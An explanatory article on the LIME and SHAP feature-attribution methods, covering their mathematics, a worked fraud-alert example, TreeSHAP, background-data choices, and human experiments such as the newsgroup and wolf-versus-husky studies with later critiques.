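# LIME and SHAP for checking models and for explaining predictions to operators

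## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each produces a feature attribution, a list of scores measuring how much each input feature raised or lowered the prediction. A feature can be a patient's blood pressure, a word in an email or the amount of a payment. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017.

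LIME and SHAP can explain predictions from black-box models, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose computation is too large for a person to follow. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients already explain it. A neural network or a sum of a thousand decision trees has no such coefficients. LIME and SHAP build a small linear model that approximates the large one for a single input, and present the small model's coefficients as the explanation. In their general form, both methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model, because they only need to submit inputs and collect outputs.

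### Engineers and operators

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in service. In the paper's example of the first, a doctor's software predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. For trust in a model, the paper describes a known case in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome in both the training and the validation data. This made the model look accurate, but the correlation would disappear in use. An engineer would struggle to find that fault in the raw data but could easily spot it in an explanation that listed "patient ID" first.

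The same list of scores therefore has two kinds of reader. Engineers build or maintain the model, examine its explanations before or after release, and can respond by changing the data, the features or the model. Operators, such as anaesthetists, fraud analysts and air traffic controllers, act on the model's predictions at work. They must decide each case, often quickly, and cannot change the model.

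In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divided the people around a machine-learning system more finely, into six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decisions. The other three roles are the people the decisions affect, the people whose records trained the model, and the examiners who audit it. At a bank, the clerk facing a loan applicant is an operator, while the senior staff who set the lending rules are executors. Doctors and fraud analysts usually do both jobs, so they can simply be called operators. According to the paper, creators want to understand the system well enough to improve its accuracy, efficiency, fairness or safety, and executors want to make good decisions. Tomsett and colleagues listed LIME among the methods that might help operators, but they reasoned from roles and scenarios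 and did not test this in an experiment.

### How LIME works

LIME starts by describing the input in parts that a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this description the interpretable representation. The parts of a text are its words, and the parts of an image are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. The model may work on something different, such as word embeddings (strings of numbers that stand for words) or three colour values per pixel. LIME writes the original input as a row of ones, $x'$, with one position for each part. Changing a one to a zero turns that part off, which deletes a word or paints a super-pixel grey.

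The next step is to make altered copies of the input. LIME draws at random how many parts to keep, then draws which ones, and repeats this a few thousand times. It converts each row of ones and zeros, $z'$, back into a real text or image, $z$, submits that to the model and records the output $f(z)$. A copy that lacks one word is still close to the original, while a copy that lacks most of its words is far from it. LIME weights every copy by its closeness, using an exponential kernel:

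$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images) and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Only near-copies count when $\sigma$ is small, but heavily damaged copies also count when it is large.

LIME then fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs. The full objective is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

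The sum is the weighted squared error between the model and its linear stand-in. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text and images, it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ parts and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to $K$ entries. Testing every set of $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits a coefficient for each chosen part by least squares, and these coefficients are the scores.

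The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on how fast the model runs and how many altered copies of the input it runs on. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier at the time, took about ten minutes.

They also named two weaknesses. First, the chosen parts cannot describe some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, so turning patches off will not reveal the rule. Second, if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no straight-line fit will be faithful, meaning close to what the model really does. LIME can at least measure this error on its own altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing the user the result.

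### A fraud alert, explained by LIME

Suppose a fraud model uses three features of a payment: the customer is on a new device (A), the address is foreign (B), and the amount is large (C). All three hold for this payment, and the model gives a fraud probability of 0.70. Three features have only eight on/off combinations, so LIME can use all of them instead of drawing random samples. In this example, a combination's weight halves for each feature that is off, which is exactly the exponential kernel with $D^2$ equal to the number of features off and $\sigma^2 = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44. There is no limit on the number of features in the explanation.

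| Features known | Model's output | LIME's weight | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 1/8 | −0.063 |
| A | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.259 |
| B | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.259 |
| C | 0.15 | 1/4 | 0.009 |
| A, B | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.581 |
| A, C | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.331 |
| B, C | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.331 |
| A, B, C | 0.70 | 1 | 0.654 |

The least-squares fit has an intercept of −0.063 and coefficients of about 0.322 for the new device, 0.322 for the foreign address and 0.072 for the large amount. The ranking is sensible, but the linear model gives 0.654 for the payment it is meant to explain, where the fraud model gave 0.70. For a payment with nothing known, the linear model gives a negative probability. If an engineer had limited the explanation to two features, it would have omitted the large amount, and the fitted value for this payment would have fallen to 0.630.

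A and B each add 0.10 to the starting value of 0.10 when alone, but together they add 0.50. A linear model cannot reproduce that, so the regression spreads its error over the eight rows, with less error on rows with high weights.

### Shapley values

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. How much an employee adds depends on who else is there. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging how much the payoff changes when a player arrives, over every possible order of arrival. In an explanation, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output.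 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained predictions this way before SHAP existed.

The six possible orders for the fraud alert, and the rise in the model's output as each feature arrives, are these:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
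| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.067 |

Every row adds up to 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70, and so do the averages. Written as a formula, with $M$ features in a set $N$ and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

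The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$.

The explanation does not show how the new device's score of 0.267 is made up. The score is the sum of 0.10 that the device adds alone, half of the extra 0.30 that appears only when device and address occur together, and a third of a further 0.05 that needs all three features. In this model a new device with nothing else suspicious adds 0.10, but an analyst who reads "new device: +0.267" could reasonably suppose that any payment from a new device carries 0.267 of extra risk, and LIME's 0.322 could lead to the same mistake.

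### The three properties and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form, a starting value plus one number for each feature present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

They then listed three properties that such an explanation ought to have.

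*Local accuracy* requires the starting value and the scores to sum to the model's output for the input being explained. The Shapley scores for the fraud alert have this property (0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70), but LIME's scores do not.

*Missingness* requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Lundberg's group later stated the property more broadly, so that a feature scores zero if adding it never changes the output.

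*Consistency* requires that if a model changes so that it depends on a feature at least as strongly as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small decision trees to show that established methods break this rule. Model A gives a disease risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so cough matters more in Model B. For a patient with both symptoms, an earlier heuristic, which follows the patient's path through the tree, cuts the score for cough from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B because Model B tests for cough first. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35.

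By Lundberg and Lee's theorem, exactly one explanation of this additive form has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. They derived the theorem from a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. Young's result also required symmetry, meaning that features with identical effects get identical scores, but Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency guarantees symmetry in their setting.

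*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample to the claim, made in a paper with more than 29,000 citations, that only Shapley values have all three properties. The counterexample removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in the model's output when it is removed. Applied to the fraud alert in the order A, B, C, it gives the new device (A) 0.45, the foreign address (B) 0.10 and the large amount (C) 0.05. These scores sum to 0.60, and the method has all three properties, yet A and B get very unequal scores even though they are interchangeable in this model. Van Batenburg also proved that Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is added as an explicit fourth condition and the conditions apply only to features actually present.

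A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes an output for every subset of features (the second column of the LIME table above) but doesn't specify how to produce those outputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) collected several ways to produce them from the same model and input, each with its own Shapley values. They concluded that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer any particular set of scores. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem to defend a printed list of scores, but the theorem still settles how to divide the credit once someone has fixed the subset outputs.

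Lundberg and his co-authors also appealed to intuition. In 2018 they showed 34 people recruited online the tree of Model A and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The most common answer was the equal split that Shapley values give. In two similar exercises in the 2017 paper, with 30 and 52 people, the participants' answers were also closer to SHAP's than to those of the rival methods. Participants in these studies could see the entire model and only had to say what seemed fair. They did not use the scores to make a decision, so the results support the division rule but do not show whether it helps an operator.

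### KernelSHAP

Shapley values can also come out of a regression like LIME's, and this is how Lundberg and Lee made them practical for any model. They kept LIME's linear model and squared error, dropped the complexity penalty, and worked out which weights would make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a subset $S$ of $M$ features the weight is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

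The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set because the denominator is zero. The program therefore constrains the fitted line to pass exactly through the output with nothing known and the output with everything known, which ensures local accuracy. Between these ends the weights are symmetrical. With ten features, a subset of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five gets about 0.0014. LIME's weights are instead highest next to the original input and fall as more of it is removed. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME.

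For the fraud alert, the formula gives each of the six middle rows a weight of one third. With the intercept fixed at 0.10 and the three coefficients required to sum to 0.60, minimising the squared error over those six rows gives coefficients of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.067, as before.

LIME's scores differ from SHAP's here because the two methods weight the same eight outputs differently. In this example, both scores for the new device are weighted averages of the amounts by which A raises the output, which are 0.10 when nothing else is known, 0.40 when B is known, 0.10 when C is known and 0.45 when both are. The Shapley value weights these 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. LIME weights them 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, so the last figure, the effect of A in a payment otherwise like this one, counts for nearly half. The same happens with B. LIME therefore includes much of the joint effect of device and address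 in both features' scores. Its three scores sum to 0.717, and a negative intercept offsets part of the excess.

LIME's scores are therefore slopes. They describe how the output tends to move as features change near this payment, so adding them up as portions of the 0.60 rise gives the wrong total. SHAP's scores are portions of the rise, but SHAP's line fits some of the near neighbours worse than LIME's because it has to match the model both when no features are known and when all of them are. With the new device and the large amount known but not the address, the model gives 0.25, LIME's line gives 0.331 and SHAP's line gives 0.433. The 0.046 gap between LIME's 0.654 and the model's 0.70 shows that LIME lacks local accuracy, but it is not evidence that SHAP better predicts what would happen if one detail of the payment were different.

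The exact regression still needs an output for every subset. Three features have 8 subsets, twenty have more than a million and thirty have more than a billion. KernelSHAP therefore fits the line to a random sample of subsets, so its scores are estimates that can vary from one run to the next. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, attribute part of the error to the use of a straight line. A line fitted to every subset recovers the Shapley values of any model, however strongly its features interact, but a line fitted to a sample may not. Their method adds terms for combinations such as A-and-B to the fit and then divides each term equally among its members. They also explain why accuracy improves when subsets are drawn in pairs, each with its complement (A alone, then B and C), as programmers had long done. They prove that this pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a fit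 that includes a term for every pair of features.

### What "absent" means

All of this presupposes an output for a payment whose device is unknown, and most models will not accept an input with a hole in it. As Chen and colleagues put it, a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game until someone defines what it means for a feature to be missing. LIME's grey patches and deleted words are one such definition. SHAP usually fills the hole with values from background data, a set of reference examples. For each reference example the program keeps the known features of the payment, borrows the others from the example, and runs the model; $v(S)$ is the average of the results:

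$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x^b \in E} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^b_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

where $E$ is the background set, $x_S$ the payment's own values for the known features, and $x^b_{\bar S}$ the borrowed values for the rest. The starting value, 0.10 in the fraud case, is then the model's average output over the background data.

A different background gives different scores. Suppose the background was one ordinary payment, with a known device, a domestic address and a small amount. Replacing it with a payment that is equally ordinary, except that it also came from a new device, changes the starting value to 0.20 and the scores to 0 for the new device, 0.425 for the foreign address and 0.075 for the large amount. The model and the suspicious payment are unchanged. The new device now scores 0 because the suspicious payment no longer differs from the background in that respect. Both lists of scores are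 correct, but they compare the payment with different backgrounds, and an analyst who sees only the scores can't tell which background was used.

The scores can mislead in this way even for a simple linear model. Chen and colleagues describe one that uses height, weight and gender, and set the reference value of every feature to zero. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the programmer coded male as 0, but −10 if the programmer coded male as 1 in an otherwise identical model. Averaging over many reference examples avoids relying on one arbitrary value. Engineers commonly take a moderate number of rows from the training or test data. They can choose a large sample at random, but for a small one Chen and colleagues suggest clustering, so that the rows cover the range of the data. Engineers can also choose reference examples from a specific group. If the examples are all older men, the scores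 explain why one older man's risk differs from that of older men in general, which may be what a doctor wants to know.

Borrowing values regardless of the known features, which Chen and colleagues call the marginal approach, can create inputs that never occur, such as a very tall person with a child's weight. The conditional approach borrows only values that are plausible given the known features. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP this way, but they used the marginal approach as an approximation because plausible values are hard to estimate. When features are correlated, the two approaches give different results, and the conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

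The engineer also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs of a model's scores and the top-ranked feature can change depending on whether the output is a probability, log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) or a yes-or-no decision. The effect is milder in the fraud model. Suppose the bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.50, and someone asks why a payment was blocked. Only payments with both a new device and a foreign address score above 0.50, so those two features get half the credit each. The large amount gets none, although it did raise the probability.

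### TreeSHAP

Sampling is slow when there are many features and many predictions to explain. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a way to avoid it for models built from decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits, each a test of one feature, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. A feature's Shapley value for the ensemble is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so the method can explain each tree separately and add the results.

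The output of one tree for one subset of known features is simple to compute. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the input takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training examples that went down that branch. In Model A above, with half of the training examples on each side, a patient with a fever and an unknown cough gets the average of 80 and 0, which is 40. Repeating this for every subset takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ features, which is infeasible for large $M$.

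TreeSHAP follows all the subsets down the tree together. On the way to each leaf, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would arrive there. It separates the sizes because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on size. If a tree tests the same feature twice on one path, the algorithm undoes its first update before making the second. The algorithm is fast because a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it, and a tree of depth $D$ tests at most $D$ features on any path. The running time falls to the order of $TLD^2$. For 100 features and trees of depth 10, a factor of about $10^{30}$ becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of such a model, with 1,000 trees, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later removed one of the two factors of $D$.

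TreeSHAP's attributions are exact, so they do not change between runs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated how much processor time a model-agnostic method would need to reach low sampling noise on their records of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, described by 333 features. It would need almost two days for scores on single features and more than three years for scores on pairs of features. With TreeSHAP, an engineer can compute an attribution for every row of a large dataset and look for patterns across them.

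TreeSHAP is less general than KernelSHAP or LIME because it requires the feature and threshold used at each split in the model's trees, and the number of training examples that went each way. It can't explain a neural network, which has no splits. A bank also can't use it on a vendor's fraud model that returns only a score, even if the model is made of trees. The bank would have to use KernelSHAP or LIME instead.

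TreeSHAP also has to define what it means for a feature to be missing. The procedure above, which averages over branches weighted by training counts, needs no separate background data and was the default in the 2019 software. The software also offered a mode that treats features as independent and takes missing values from a background set. Each mode computes exact scores under its own definition, but when features are correlated, the two can give different scores for the same prediction.

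## Spot-checking with LIME: newsgroup posts, wolves and huskies

LIME explains one prediction at a time, but an engineer usually has to decide whether to release a whole model. In spot-checking, the engineer tries to judge the model by inspecting the explanations of a few chosen predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with human participants in their 2016 paper, in two experiments on a text classifier and one on an image classifier.

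### A classifier that relied on headers

The text came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 internet discussion group posts often used to test classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly labelled 94.0% of posts it had not seen in training. But when they explained one of its predictions, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

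The held-out posts contained the same headers and names, so accuracy on them could not reveal the fault. To measure the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. They also trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
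| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little useful outside the newsgroups. An engineer who compared only the held-out scores would have released it. Reading the posts might not have revealed its problems either. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing these problems.

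### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

The newsgroup classifier shows that it can be reasonable to trust a prediction without trusting the model. Suppose a moderator uses it to sort new posts in the same newsgroups. A prediction of "atheism" based on the word "Posting" has a silly reason but is probably correct, since nearly all posts with that word came from the atheism group. If the moderator rejected every prediction with a silly reason, they would lose many correct ones. But an engineer who plans to use the classifier on web pages should reject the model because of the same explanation.

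The paper's three human experiments all concern trust in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues studied trust in single predictions only by simulation. They took classifiers of book and DVD reviews, marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then tried to identify the untrustworthy predictions from their explanations. LIME's explanations gave better results than three alternatives for every classifier tested. However, this definition concerns the reasons for a prediction, and an untrustworthy prediction can still be correct. The simulation therefore does not show whether LIME would help an operator tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

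### Submodular pick

The result of a spot-check can depend on which predictions the engineer looks at. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives an example from the same collection, using a classifier that separated posts about cryptography from posts about electronics with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", and the paper describes these words as relevant and the model as seeming very credible. For another post, the selected words were uninformative. Anyone who knew the newsgroup would have had reason to doubt the model even from the first post, because David Sternlight was a frequent poster there and Netcom was an internet provider.

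Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick, or SP-LIME, for choosing which predictions to show. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method first runs LIME on every available input and puts the results in an explanation matrix $W$, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s score in the explanation of document $i$, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an overall importance,

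$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

so a word that helps to explain many predictions counts for more. The coverage of a set of documents $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

A word's importance counts toward coverage only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The method starts with no documents and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most, until it reaches the budget.

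The paper illustrates this with a toy example of five documents and five words, in which every entry is simply one or zero. This matrix fits the paper's description:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

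Suppose the budget is two documents. Documents 2 and 3 tie for the highest coverage, 3.41, and the method takes document 2. Document 3 would now add nothing, because the user has already seen f2 and f3. Document 1 would add 1 and document 5 would add 2, so the method takes document 5. Together, documents 2 and 5 cover every word except f1, for a total of 5.41 out of a possible 6.41. Two random documents would cover 4.19 on average. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out document 5, the only one that contains f4 and f5.

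Finding the best set of documents is too slow for large collections. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the document that increases coverage most, always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee relies on coverage being submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it.

The guarantee is about covering LIME's importance scores, not finding faults. A word that affects only a few predictions has low importance, so the examples chosen within the budget may miss a rare fault. By contrast, "Posting" occurred in more than a fifth of the training posts. SP-LIME is also slow. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text models, points out that SP-LIME needs a LIME explanation for every input before it can choose any. At ten minutes per image, the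 time LIME took with the Inception network, 1,000 images would take about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no version of SP-LIME for images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

They first used a simulation to compare submodular pick with choosing explanations at random. They gave product reviews ten artificial features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user recognised any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the artificial features seen so far. Over 800 runs, the user chose the forest with higher test accuracy more often with submodular pick than with random choice, especially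 after only a few explanations. Real users don't recognise every bad feature on sight, so the next experiment tested the method on people.

### Crowd workers choose and repair a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six posts. Each post came with two explanations side by side, one for the original classifier and one for the cleaned classifier, and each explanation had up to six words. The worker then had to choose which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and selection method had 100 participants.

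*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that, with LIME explanations, 89% of workers chose the cleaned classifier when submodular pick selected the posts, and 75% did when the posts were random. Guessing would give 50%, and with groups of 100, chance would rarely produce a 14-point gap between them. Because the workers had to choose one classifier over another, general suspicion could not lead them to the right answer. LIME also beat a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes.

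The task becomes much harder when the worse classifier doesn't rely on obviously absurd words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, asked people to pick the more reasonable of two neural networks from the three words each relied on most in a single text. Answers scored from −1 (wrong and confident) to 1 (right and confident). On Amazon product reviews, where the worse network had had too little training, LIME averaged −0.02 and words highlighted at random averaged 0.02. On abstracts of scientific articles, where the worse network had learned from narrower topics, LIME averaged 0.03 and random words −0.11. These participants judged from one text at a time, while the newsgroup workers saw six, which may explain some of the difference.

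In the second newsgroup experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts, with ten explanatory words for each post, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed explanations of the new version to other workers. Ten people in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. The workers knew nothing about the web pages used to test the retrained classifiers.

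Accuracy on the web pages improved, more with submodular pick than with random posts. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn produced a better classifier in just under 11 minutes. They removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random choice. Of the 200 words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers, which suggests that they applied shared common sense rather than personal taste. No group deleted words without seeing explanations, for instance from a list of the most frequent words in each class, where "Posting" might also have stood out.

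Other evidence suggests that this kind of repair does not require LIME. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, also trained a classifier on newsgroup posts and tested it on web pages about religion. Their crowd workers looked at word clouds summarising what each internal feature of a neural network responded to, and voted on which features to switch off. The network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages and fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts. The cleaned classifier of 2016 also did better on the web pages and worse on the newsgroup posts. The word clouds came from a different explanation method, so the common factor is that people who knew the subject could see which words the model used.

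Submodular pick's advantage over random choice did not appear in a different task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 480 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some first studied ten example reviews with the words that mattered most to a classifier highlighted. The researchers chose the examples by submodular pick, at random, or by a rule that repeated important words at intervals. The participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of training. Participants had to learn the classifier's patterns and apply them, which is much harder than noticing that a pattern is absurd.

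### Wolves and huskies

For the image experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They selected 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the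 patches behind each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore named snow only after they had seen the explanations. The 12 who named it earlier had all suggested other patterns too. After seeing the explanations, the students were much more certain.

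Most of the students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, probably in part because of the choice of photographs. Its two mistakes were on the photographs in which snow and wolves did not appear together. The researchers could include these because they knew the fault, but an engineer who does not know the fault cannot. The experiment also lacked a sound classifier for comparison. If the students would have lost some trust in a good model too after seeing patchy heatmaps of it, the fall from ten to three would be weaker evidence that they could spot a bad one.

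### The missing control group

Every student saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations, or changed their answers because they were asked the same questions again. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) lists the 2016 paper among studies that demonstrate a method without comparing it to a baseline.

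They also measured how well people can find biases without explanations. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks and trained a classifier on them with planted biases towards colour and rotation. Thirty people studied a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score, and 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. These results are close to the 44% of students who named snow before they saw LIME's output. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used the same animals in a later experiment with 240 people. Those who simply compared pictures with predictions found biases about as well as those who saw counterfactual explanations (altered pictures that change the prediction), and better than those who saw explanations based on visual concepts. Neither study tested LIME, but they show that looking at pictures and predictions is a fairly strong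 alternative that an explanation method has to beat.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the wolf and husky test again with proper controls. They split 242 people into eight groups of about 30. One group saw only images and predictions. A second saw a heatmap of what stands out to the human eye, computed without the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention. The other six groups each saw heatmaps from a different explanation method. Participants studied 15 images over three sessions, and after each session they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without explanations. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing wolves from huskies didn't help participants predict them.

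After the last session, the group without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly and the group with the irrelevant heatmap 61.4%. With the best method, Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activity, people predicted 84.1% correctly. With Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, the figure was 78.1%. Three of the six methods, including Occlusion, beat the no-explanation group by a statistically significant margin. LIME was not tested, but Occlusion works on a similar principle. These results make it unlikely that a second look explains the whole change among the 27 students.

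The same study also suggests why snow was an easy case. When Colin and colleagues used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that a standard image classifier often confused, none of the six methods helped. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the background behind a wolf, the viewer can see the snow and guess that the classifier relies on it, but a highlighted fox's ear could point to shape, colour or texture.

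LIME can also miss a background like snow. Its image software fills a removed patch with that patch's average colour, and Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, noted that removed snow then becomes an off-white patch that still looks like snow. They tested a different classifier on a photograph that it labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they filled all but one patch with average colours, the probability was still 77%, but with black it fell to 9%. They therefore doubted the role of snow in the 2016 example. But the researchers in that example had planted the fault and checked the classifier on 60 other photographs, so the evidence for the fault did not depend on LIME. The risk is greater in an ordinary spot-check, where an engineer might see no weight on the background and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations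 by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the 2016 experiment without human participants. LIME did highlight snowy patches, but the results depended heavily on how it sampled the altered images.

### Faults that common sense can recognise

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the faults before recruiting participants, and they chose cases in which the explanation would look wrong to an ordinary person. Nobody needs training to see that "Host" is a poor sign of atheism or that snow does not make a dog a wolf. The experiments are good evidence that people can recognise such a fault once an explanation shows it to them, but weaker evidence about models whose features could plausibly be either sensible or spurious.

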